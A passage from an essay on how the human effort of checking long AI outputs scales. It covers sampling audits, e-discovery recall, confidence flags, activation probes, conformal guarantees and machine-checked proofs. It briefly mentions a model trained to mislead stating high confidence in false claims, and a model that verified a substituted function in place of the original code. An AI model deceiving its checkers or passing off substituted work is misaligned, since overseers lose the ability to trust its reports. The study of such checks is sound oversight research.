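| 30,000 | 297 | about 2,850 |
| 3,000,000 | 299 | about 285,000 |

Some cases fall in between. For example, if the number of errors a user can tolerate grows with the square root of the length, so does the number of checks needed, which is about 9,450 for 3 million claims.

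A better-designed audit can't avoid the growth in the right-hand column. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study programs that filter a large collection and discard what seems irrelevant. They prove that any valid audit must examine on the order of *N*/*m* of the *N* discarded items to show that fewer than *m* are relevant, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. The same reasoning applies to false claims if checking one claim reveals nothing about the rest, as in the single-error bound.

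Effort also grows linearly with length if the user limits the number of errors expected to remain after correction, just as it does with a fixed limit on expected loss. If a model gets 1% of claims wrong, the user must check all but 500 of them to keep the expected number of remaining errors at five, however long the output is. Whether sampling is enough therefore depends on whether harm comes from the share of claims that are wrong or from their number.

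### Uses in which only the total matters

In litigation, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, called *responsive* documents. A large case can involve over a million documents, and courts don't expect either side to find every responsive one, because they weigh completeness against cost. The usual measure of completeness is *recall*, the share of responsive documents that the search found.

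*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a study by the law firm Redgrave in which a generative AI tool judged 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and considered 73 of them responsive. The tool had found 87.7% of those, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.9% to 94.2%. The expert agreed with the tool on 28.6% of the documents it had marked as responsive. A sample of the same size would have been about as informative for a collection of a million documents if the same share were responsive.

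That proviso matters because the estimate of recall is based on 73 documents, not 1,000. Cormack and Grossman mention an older test collection of emails in which typically 0.6% were responsive to a given request. A random sample of 1,000 of those emails would contain about six responsive ones, and the expert would have to read around 12,000 to find 73.

The estimate also depends on who does the checking. The contract lawyers who had reviewed the same documents rejected 34% of those the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. Dodge and Romig assume an inspector who never overlooks a defect. A checker who notices 60% of errors needs 498 clean checks instead of 299 to support the 1% limit, but that number still doesn't depend on the output's length. Disagreement about what counts as an error is harder to correct for. The tool's 88% recall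 measures its agreement with one expert, and another expert might have led to a different figure.

Cormack and Grossman also report that their own method, a conventional machine-learning program trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions, did about as well as the AI tool. Because that number is fixed, the human work would not grow with the collection. However, they tested this on only one case, not on the full archive of 1.4 million documents that Redgrave's documents came from.

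Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no number of checks on the documents a filter kept can show how many relevant ones it discarded, so the checker has to sample the discarded documents. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns against sampling only those. Suppose 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the missed documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection. The filter could still have missed half of the relevant documents.

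Courts have not settled how much of this review the other side may see. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn let an AI tool make the final decisions and had people review samples from each category (DLA Piper, 2026). The plaintiffs asked for an estimate of what the tool had wrongly discarded. The judge refused and applied the disclosure rule that already governed older review software (Arnold & Porter, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, 2026). But in July 2026 a court in the same district ordered a party to hand over a sample (Paul Hastings, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*).

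Researchers who use a model to label a large body of text are in a similar position, since they usually want a total or an average rather than any particular label. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for correcting such estimates. Suppose a model labels a million sentences from company reports and marks 12% of them as about diversity. People then label a random 500 of the sentences and mark 10%, where the model marked 13%. The model therefore overcounts by about three percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 9%. The researchers can calculate a valid confidence interval for that estimate without assuming anything about how the model works.

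Good machine labels make the interval narrower, but with the original method, poor ones could make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when machine-scored items are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between machine and human scores. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%.

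Gao and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of translation systems, with 20 to 200 human-scored items and 800 scored only by machine. When they used a language model's scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. But one common significance test could be overconfident when the human sample was small.

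The number of human labels needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. The effort of checking therefore grows more slowly than the output, but this holds only for estimating an average, and the researcher with the corrected 9% still doesn't know which of the million labels are wrong.

### Clusters, stakes and new models

Errors in a report often cluster, for instance where the model misread one source. A sample of claims drawn at random from the whole text is still valid, but clustering makes it unreliable to check a few whole pages instead, which takes less effort because neighbouring claims tend to share evidence. Suppose a report has 100 pages of 30 claims each, and every claim on one page is wrong. Checking 300 claims drawn at random from the whole report gives about a 96% chance of including at least one from that page, while checking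 the 300 claims on ten random pages gives only a 10% chance.

A report with an acceptable average error rate can also have a bad chapter. If 1% of a report's 3,000 claims are wrong, all 30 errors could be in one chapter of 100 claims. When quality is uneven, Dodge and Romig recommend *stratified* sampling, which draws from each part of the batch in proportion to its size. About ten of the 299 checks would then fall in the bad chapter, probably enough to find an error there. But ten checks without an error only show that a chapter's error rate is below about 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, the checker would have to read 95 of the chapter's 100 claims, and the work would grow in proportion to the number of chapters.

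Stratifying works better when some errors are more serious than others. In their tables, Dodge and Romig treat all defects counted together as equally serious, and they caution that sampling may not be suitable at all for vital characteristics. A checker can put the doses in a medical report in one group and the other claims in another. If 60 of 3,000 claims are doses, checking all 60 and a sample of the rest means about 350 checks in total.

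A checker who samples some groups more heavily than others has to reweight the results before drawing conclusions about the whole. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a human audit of 150 automatically graded answers, stratified by grade. The paper presents the audit as a test of how sensitive its results are to grading mistakes, not as an estimate of accuracy across all the answers.

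A user who samples every output can safely change models, because each sample is evidence about the text it came from. The guarantee fails when a user checks one output and relies on the result for later ones. Dodge and Romig require each batch to come from one source under the same conditions, and they use the record of earlier batches only to choose a sample size that keeps inspection work low. If that record is out of date, the inspector does more work than necessary, but the protection holds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that a team must finalize its system before anyone looks at the audit results. If the team rewrites its prompt to remove the errors the audit found, it needs a new sample.

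*Sequential* sampling reduces the work by using early results to determine how much more to check. In Dodge and Romig's version, the inspector takes a small first sample, accepts or rejects the batch if the result is clear, and otherwise takes a second sample. This generally reduces inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as half. But the inspector has to choose the rule beforehand. A checker who fails an output on 299 claims and then decides to try 299 new ones raises the probability of passing an output at the 1% limit from 5% to nearly 10%.

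Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, develop valid stopping rules for lawyers who review documents in an order that a program keeps updating. They find that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of reading. With a small sample, the lawyers can't tell when they have reached their target for recall, so they keep reading.

### What sampling requires

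To pass reliably, a model has to be much more accurate than the limit its user sets. To pass the 299-claim test 95% of the time, it can get only about one claim in 5,800 wrong, an error rate 58 times lower than the test's 1% limit. Safety-critical work often requires a much lower limit, which takes a proportionally larger sample.

The output should also consist of claims that a checker can judge one at a time, each with a pointer to its evidence. Otherwise, a checker who samples a claim from page 412 may have to read much of the preceding text to judge it. Even if each claim can be judged alone, the checker needs a separate test for inconsistencies between claims, which a sample of single claims will miss. For example, one claim may be that a committee has five members and another that its members cast six votes.

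Someone must also be willing and able to reject an output. Dodge and Romig found that manufacturers looked for and fixed the causes of defects to avoid the cost of inspecting failed batches. A company that subscribes to a model has less influence, because it pays for the extra checking itself and can't repair the model. If it has a deadline and no replacement for a failed report, it may use the report anyway, and the ten hours of checking will have made no difference.

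## The view that people need check only what is flagged

Sampling can show that few of a report's claims are wrong, but it leaves most of the errors in place. To remove them without reading everything, a person has to know where to look. People who favour flagging think a model, or a program that monitors it, can often show where by marking doubtful claims with a *flag*. The person then checks the flagged claims and accepts the rest.

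Suppose a language model writes a report with 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a program flags 100 claims, including 16 of the wrong ones. At two minutes per claim, a person can check the flagged claims in 3 hours 20 minutes, a tenth of the time the whole report would take. Four errors remain among the 900 claims that nobody checked. If the model and the program do equally well on longer reports, both the checking time and the number of missed errors grow in proportion to length.

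| Claims | Wrong | Flagged | Time to check flagged claims | Errors missed | Time if only wrong claims had flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 3 h 20 min | 4 | 40 min |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 33 h 20 min | 40 | 6 h 40 min |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | about 333 h | 400 | 66 h 40 min |

The last column shows that even perfect flags wouldn't make effort grow more slowly than output, because as long as 2% of claims are wrong, somebody has to look at 2% of claims. Effort grows more slowly only if the flagged share falls as outputs get longer. A program could do this by always flagging the 100 most doubtful claims, but in a report with 200 errors, a person checking only those claims could correct at most half of the errors.

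For a user who can't accept any errors, flags help mainly with short outputs. If each claim independently has a 0.4% chance of being both wrong and unflagged, a report of 200 claims has a 45% chance of containing no missed errors, and a report of 1,000 claims has less than a 2% chance.

A user can estimate how many errors the program misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged claims, as lawyers do with documents a filter has discarded. But even if 299 checks find no errors, the report of 10,000 claims could contain almost 90 that the program missed.

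### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to produce flags is to have the model state how likely each claim is to be right and flag the claims that score below some threshold. This requires wrong claims to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can be *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, without separating right claims from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 76% of the time and states 76% for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which claims are wrong.

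Some recent models are well calibrated when each answer gets a single confidence score. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged 83.8%. For many other models, stated confidence averaged 99% or 100%, but they were right only 56–72% of the time.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly and scored 0.103. It would have scored 0.182 by stating 76% every time, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. The benchmark's one human tester scored 0.105.

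The answers a model is most confident about matter most for flagging, because nobody will check them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a test in which models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. For most of the models, even the highest rating was not a safe reason to skip checking. GPT-5.2 was the exception, as its confidence and accuracy at that level differed by less than one percentage point. The difference was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

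A model's confidence is less informative on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, which is high enough to help people decide which results to check first but too low to justify skipping any.

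A long report needs a separate score for each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its answer into claims and state its confidence in each. They found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together let the model earn a high reward by giving every claim high confidence. They therefore trained confidence first and accuracy second, and excluded the words that expressed confidence from the second stage's reward. *LoVeC* (2025) also separates the two aims by training a model to give its false sentences low confidence without penalising it for writing them.

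On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, Liu and Wang's method reached an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.575 for an earlier calibration method. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, so the trained model was no better at pointing out the mistakes that remained.

### Signals from how the model produced an answer

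Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the groups are. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives ten answers about the year a treaty was signed. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33, and if the model gives five different years twice each, the entropy is about 1.61. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

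Researchers developed semantic entropy in 2023, mainly for short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues compared it with *probes*, small programs that read a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while writing. Their simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each word or piece of a word and converts it into a probability that the word belongs to an invented name, date or citation. To train the probes, they had another model search the web and label the names, dates and similar details in thousands of texts as supported or not.

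For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. When allowed to flag 10% of the correct details, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones. At those rates, it would catch about 14 of the 20 errors in the report of 1,000 claims and raise 98 false alarms, which is somewhat worse than the program in the example. On short trivia answers, the probe caught 95% of the invented details.

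These figures are approximate because the labels contained mistakes. When the researchers planted known errors in text, the labelling model found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also target invented details, but many factual errors connect real things wrongly, such as by crediting a real scientist with somebody else's prize. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes use.

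Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide. However, a probe attached to one open model also worked on text from other models, typically with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models state facts that a smaller one hasn't learned. If so, a user who monitors a strong closed model with a probe on a weaker open one should expect the probe to make more mistakes.

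A program can also flag answers based on what happened while the model was working. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, normally three times each. In one version of the test, the folder also contained irrelevant documents, and the models sometimes had to answer after using up their search budget. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers, of which 26 were wrong. It had run out of budget before giving 25 of its answers, and 14 of those were wrong. Checking only those 25 answers, a fifth of the total, would have found more than half of the errors. The same rule would have been less useful for Anthropic's Fable 5, which ran out of budget more than half the time.

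The number of documents a question required also helped predict whether the answer would be right. With irrelevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups but only two-thirds of those that needed five. According to Sánchez, the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. The test is small, and an audit found that some of its conclusions depended on how a program graded the answers. Still, the results suggest that flags can use information about the task as well as the model's stated confidence.

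### Removing claims until the rest meet a limit

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to get one by using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that chooses a cutoff from past cases. To have at least a 90% chance that an edited answer contains no false claims, a user would proceed as follows:

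1. Collect 99 questions typical of the intended use, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Have a person mark every claim as true or false.
3. Score each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by counting how often a claim reappeared in five fresh answers to the same question.
4. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims.
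5. Put the 99 cutoffs in order and take the 90th lowest.
6. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

A new answer also has a lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims, but nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, this cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the cutoffs are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the user chose. In general, with *c* labelled answers and a tolerated failure probability *α*, the user takes the cutoff whose rank is (*c* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

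The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, an assumption that statisticians call *exchangeability*. It also holds only on average over all questions, so answers about obscure people could fail much more often than answers about famous ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension with guarantees for subgroups of questions, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cutoff to each question.

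Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4, now a very old model. Deleting roughly half of the claims raised the share of biographies with no false claims from less than a third to about 80%. For mathematics problems, deleting only about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

Once the user has labelled the first set, nobody has to read later outputs, so the human effort per output falls towards zero as the number of outputs grows. But a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 outputs in the first set, and labelling them takes about 1,267 hours if each has 2,000 claims. Longer outputs also contain more false claims, any of which might score highly, so the cutoff tends to rise and the method deletes more true claims. To keep those true claims, the user can have a person check every claim below the cutoff instead of deleting it. For the GPT-4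 biographies, that would have meant checking about half of all claims.

The guarantee can fail when new cases don't resemble the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small open models that answered from reference texts. When they set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. They could restore the guarantee by adding enough false claims to the labelled set, but the stricter cutoff then left many answers empty, which satisfied the guarantee because an empty answer contains no false claims.

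They also found that small programs trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Computation is therefore unlikely to limit this approach. But a user who changes the model, or starts asking about something new, needs a new set of labelled answers.

### What translators did with highlights

Better flags save time only if they change how people read. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Of the 42 translators, 24 did the main editing task, six made corrections that the researchers used to create one set of highlights, and 12 judged the quality of the results.

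The researchers divided the 24 editors into four groups, with three editors per language in each. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked, and a third saw highlights where the translation model had been uncertain. The last group saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed, to show how much very good highlights could help. The researchers recorded editing times and keystrokes and planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and missing negations.

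No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Translators' usual speed predicted their editing time better than which highlights they saw. In a statistical model, highlights sped up the Italian group but made little difference to the Dutch one. When the same translators worked with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think highlights in medical texts may have prompted slow checks of terminology.

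Highlights did improve one aspect of quality, as translators who saw them corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors than those who didn't. But most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The human-made highlights led to only modest improvements over the automatic ones, so more accurate flags might not save much time either.

Some translators said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors. That was sensible, since they were responsible for the whole translation, but it meant the highlights couldn't save them any reading. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much time people would save by skipping unflagged text, or how many errors they would miss if they trusted that text too readily. With only three translators per language in each group, it was also too small to measure small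 effects on speed.

### Links from claims to their sources

Some claims will need checking however good the flags are, and a link to the evidence can make each check quicker. Worledge and colleagues found that quotations took about a third as long to check as sentences that GPT-4 had written freely. If a check takes 40 seconds instead of two minutes, checking 2,000 claims takes about 22 hours instead of 67, but the time still grows in proportion to the number of claims.

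Links save less time when the linked passages don't support the claims. Suppose each check starts with 40 seconds at the linked passage, and a failed link adds two minutes of searching. If a quarter of the links fail, the average check takes 70 seconds. The links still save time unless at least two-thirds of them fail. But a checker who doesn't open a citation may accept a claim that the source contradicts.

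*Symbolic references* prevent some of these failures. To report 412 patients, the model writes a pointer to the enrolment field in a table, and an ordinary program inserts the number. The model can't miscopy the figure, so the person only has to confirm that the pointer leads to the right field. This works for values in structured data but not for sentences that interpret them.

Sánchez argues that every claim should come with a *receipt*, a trace to the evidence behind it, because the person who signs a report is accountable for it and can check a receipt before signing. One receipt may have to cover several documents. To decide whether a fund may buy more of a stock, an analyst needs the rules in force on the date of the meeting, the clause that limits large holdings, and the fund's current value from a monthly report. These documents don't mention one another, so a person with links to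 all three still has to judge whether they support the conclusion. In one case Sánchez describes, Fable 5 combined accurate numbers with an invented explanation, which someone who checked only the numbers would have missed. The paper includes no test of whether receipts help people find errors.

### Deciding when to pay for a check

When answers arrive one after another, a system can use the results of earlier checks to help decide which later answers to check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system in which one of two small, cheap models scores each answer. The system combines this score with how often the writing model gave the same answer in its other attempts at the question. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise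 sends it for a reliable check.

The system also orders reliable checks on a small random share of the answers it has confidently accepted or rejected. These checks can reveal that a cheap model is confidently accepting wrong answers, which would go unnoticed if only doubtful cases were checked. After each reliable check, the system adjusts its thresholds. This lets Hajihashemi and Shen guarantee a limit on errors over the whole stream without assuming that later questions resemble earlier ones, although the guarantee is loose until the system has seen many cases.

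In tests on mathematics, logic puzzles, algebra and trivia, the system sent 15–25% of answers for a reliable check and accepted fewer than 20% of the wrong ones, which was the limit set for it. Each cheap model, used alone, exceeded that limit on all four tasks. In the report with 20 errors, a 20% limit would let four through, as many as in the example, which is far too many for a medical record.

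GPT-4o or an ordinary program did the reliable checking in these tests, so it took no human effort. If a person spent two minutes on each checked answer, checking 15–25% of the answers would take an average of 18 to 30 seconds per answer in the whole stream. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the *regret*, the extra loss from not knowing in advance which cheap model would do best, grows sub-linearly. But the number of reliable checks still grows in proportion to the number of answers, because the random checks alone cover a fixed share of them.

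### What flagging demands of models

Checking only flagged claims takes sub-linear effort only if models make fewer errors per claim as their outputs get longer and the program wrongly flags a smaller share of correct claims. Suppose a report of 10,000 claims contains only 20 errors, as many as the report of 1,000 did, and the program still catches 16 of them. If it wrongly flags correct claims at the same rate as before, about 8.6%, it will flag around 870 claims, which take 29 hours to check. To keep the work at 3 hours 20 minutes, the rate of false alarms has to fall by a factor of ten.

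The model or the monitoring program must also be able to recognise the remaining errors as doubtful. Liu and Wang's biographies suggest that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If better training mostly removes the mistakes a model was unsure about, the remaining ones will be harder to flag. This matters more if someone has trained a model to mislead, because it could state high confidence in the false claims it was meant to pass off as true.

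Finally, flags should reflect how much damage an error would do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a small code change that has passed its tests, with no record of whether the review covered the riskiest decisions. A user who wants to limit expected loss should check a claim when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of checking. If a check costs $2, a drug dose with a 0.5% chance of being wrong is worth checking when an error would cost $10,000 (an expected loss of $50), but a street name with a 20% chance of being wrong is not worth checking when an error would cost $5 (an expected loss of $1). Ranking the claims by doubt alone would put the street name first. The rule requires probabilities that are accurate even when they are very small, and the user has to check many claims to find out whether a model's 0.5% means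 one error in 200.

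## The view that machine-checked proofs and tests can replace reading

Sampling and flagging both leave errors in the part of an output that nobody reads. People who favour formal proofs think a user can have a guarantee of no errors without reading the output. They reject the premise that a person must read an output to judge whether it is correct.

In this approach, a person writes or approves a *specification*, a statement of what the output must satisfy. The model then produces both the output and a *certificate*, such as a formal proof that the output meets the specification, and a small program checks the certificate. If the check succeeds, the person can use the output without reading either it or the proof. The person's effort therefore depends on the length of the specification, while the machine's effort depends on the length of the proof, which can be several times longer than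 the output.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. They wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program safely inside its operating system. The stranger attaches a proof that the program never accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may be hard, but the computer can check it mechanically, without trusting the sender. The commenters who answered Wentworth's halting example by asking for a proof relied on the same idea.

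Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs with a program called a *proof kernel*. A formal proof consists of many small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. (Complexity theorists also have formats, known as probabilistically checkable proofs, in which a checker needs to read only a few places.) A mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is short, and people can examine it once and then use it for every proof. Different people have also written kernels for Lean independently, so a cautious user can check a proof with more than one.

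A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof without weakening the guarantee, because the proof checker's kernel rejects every wrong proof. If people instead check only a sample of each output, a bad one can pass by luck if the model makes enough attempts.

### A sorting routine

Dafny is a programming language in which the specification stands next to the code. A specification for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers takes four lines:

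```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The first two lines name the routine and allow it to change the list. The first "ensures" line requires the result to be sorted from smallest to largest. The second requires the list to contain the same numbers as before, each as many times as before. Without this line, a routine that replaced every number with zero would pass.

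A simple sorting routine might have 20 lines. A faster one that divides the work among several processors and treats short or nearly sorted lists differently might have 2,000. A model could write either one to meet the same specification. At two minutes per line, a person would need about 67 hours to read the longer routine but only eight minutes to read the specification.

Suppose the short routine takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already in order. To prove that this works, the model supplies a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before and after every round. Here, the condition is that after *k* rounds the first *k* numbers are in order and the list still contains its original numbers. Dafny then has to establish three facts:

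1. The condition holds at the start, when *k* is 0.
2. If it holds before a round, it also holds after that round.
3. When *k* reaches the length of the list, the condition implies the specification.

Together these cover every possible list, which no set of tests can do. The 2,000-line routine would need many more invariants, but nobody has to read them, because a wrong invariant only makes the proof fail. Dafny passes the three conditions to an automatic theorem prover, so its users must trust much more software than a kernel.

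### The case for reviewing only specifications

In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes organising software development around this division of labour. Hickey argues that generating code now takes little effort and that human review is the bottleneck. Auditing 5,000 lines of generated code for memory errors and security holes is slow, exhausting and error-prone. If a kernel has checked a proof that the code satisfies a 25-line specification, engineers can read the 25 lines instead. They would rarely look at the code or the proof, just as they rarely look at the machine code a compiler produces.

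Hickey's main example is a program that forwards messages across a network. Its specification has three parts. Decoding an encoded message must return the original. The sender of a forwarded message must have permission to post on its topic. The program must forward messages only for senders within their rate limit, allocate no memory, and finish within 32 steps plus two for each byte of the message. So a specification can cover speed as well as results, if somebody thinks to include it. In the example, the reviewer sees 15 changed lines of specification and skips 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof.

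Before the reviewer sees a change, automatic checks look for unproved assumptions and confirm that the specification isn't empty. They also test whether the proof fails when bugs are added to the code, and compare the specification with examples drawn from the original request.

Hickey estimates that this would cut the attention people spend on review by more than 90%. The line counts in the network example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the saving. Hickey plans to start by comparing the number of lines in specifications with the number in code and proofs, but a line of logic may take much longer to understand than a line of code. Even if each line of specification took 20 minutes to read and each line of code took two, the 25 lines would take 8 hours 20 minutes and the 5,000 lines about 167 hours, a saving of 95%.

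Checking effort still grows linearly if the specification grows in proportion to the code, even if a program of 50,000 lines needs a specification of only 250. Effort grows sub-linearly when the specification grows more slowly than the code or, as with the sorting routine, doesn't grow at all.

Hickey reports that asking a model to specify and verify its own code raised machine costs for all five software components tested. The cost was at most 2.9 times as high, and less than 1.4 times as high for three of the components. The test used one model, with three runs per condition. Hickey also cites Kaashoek and Zeldovich's machine-checked proof of the core of xv6, a small operating system, but people designed the proof's intermediate specifications.

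People would still have work to do beyond the specification. A proof is about a mathematical description of the machine, so it can't rule out hardware faults or errors in the parts of the operating system that the description leaves out. Hickey would put the code that deals directly with hardware in a small layer that people read. When the system can't find a proof within its budget, the engineer would give it a hint or a simpler specification. In an emergency, the system would insert a check that runs while the program does, and record the missing proof as work to be done later.

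### How often models find the proofs

In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to verify ten short Python functions. The model translated each function into the language of a verification tool called Why3, wrote a specification, and had up to ten tries to fix any errors. It succeeded on nine functions and failed on bubble sort, one of the simplest ways to sort a list. Functions with only simple conditionals took 1.5 tries on average, those with counting loops took 4, and the hardest took 5.5.

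The successes are also weaker than they sound, because each proof is about the model's translation of the function. When the model couldn't verify a loop that adds up a list, it replaced the loop with a function that calls itself and verified that instead. Anyone who runs the original Python would still need to know that it does the same thing as the translation.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for verifying GPU kernels that avoids this problem. GPU kernels, which are unrelated to proof kernels, are short programs that run on graphics chips, usually to perform one operation in a neural network. The specification is a reference version written in PyTorch, a programming library, and may contain little more than an instruction to multiply two matrices. The proof has to show that the GPU program gives the same result as the reference version for every input.

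People first check a Lean description of the chip and of what each instruction does, once for each programming language. Fixed software, not a language model, then uses those definitions to translate every GPU program into Lean. Next, the system shows that no two parallel threads interfere. A model then divides the program into segments and proves that the division preserves the program's meaning. Finally, models prove that the segments together match the reference. Lean checks all of this, so a mistake by a model produces a failed proof rather than a false guarantee.

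One of their examples is a matrix multiplication program of about 300 lines, missing one instruction that makes threads wait for one another. One thread may then overwrite data that another is still reading. The program can still pass every test, because the reads may finish in time on a particular chip. LARK can't complete the proof and identifies the two threads that conflict.

Zhang and colleagues gave models 12 programs that perform single operations and five that combine several. The table shows how many each model verified in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

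| Model | Single operations (12) | Combined operations (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | not tested |

All the failures were proofs that reached the limit on attempts or money, and a failed proof doesn't show that the program is wrong. Somebody has to read the program, discard it or pay for more attempts. If a person reads the two in every 12 programs that GLM 5.3 can't verify, human effort is a sixth of what reading them all would take, but it still grows in proportion to the number of programs. Discarding those programs keeps human effort low, provided the model can write another version that it can verify.

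GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each operation it verified in PTX. Longer programs took more tokens but only slightly more attempts.

The researchers also made 42 small changes that broke verified programs, and LARK rejected every one. It then verified nine of ten programs adapted from software in actual use. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a memory cell while another writes to it. The program ignores the value it reads, so this does no harm and no test of the results would reveal it, but LARK rejects such conflicts even when they are harmless. Nine of the ten adaptations slightly changed the program's meaning, for example by using a smaller range of numbers for an index, and each proof applies only to the adapted version.

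A person who relies on these proofs still has to trust Lean, the description of the chip, and the Lean version of the PyTorch reference. A model writes the Lean version, and the system tests it but doesn't prove it correct. The proofs also treat all numbers as exact. Real chips round their results and can overflow, so a verified program may still give badly inaccurate answers, and Zhang and colleagues use tests to check for this instead. The proofs also don't rule out writing to memory outside the areas set aside for the program.

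Within those limits, LARK is a good example of sub-linear checking. Each new operation requires a new reference version, but checking a thousand GPU programs for the same operation takes no more human reading than checking one. These results don't give a success rate for ordinary software, which is longer and rarely comes with a reference version.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

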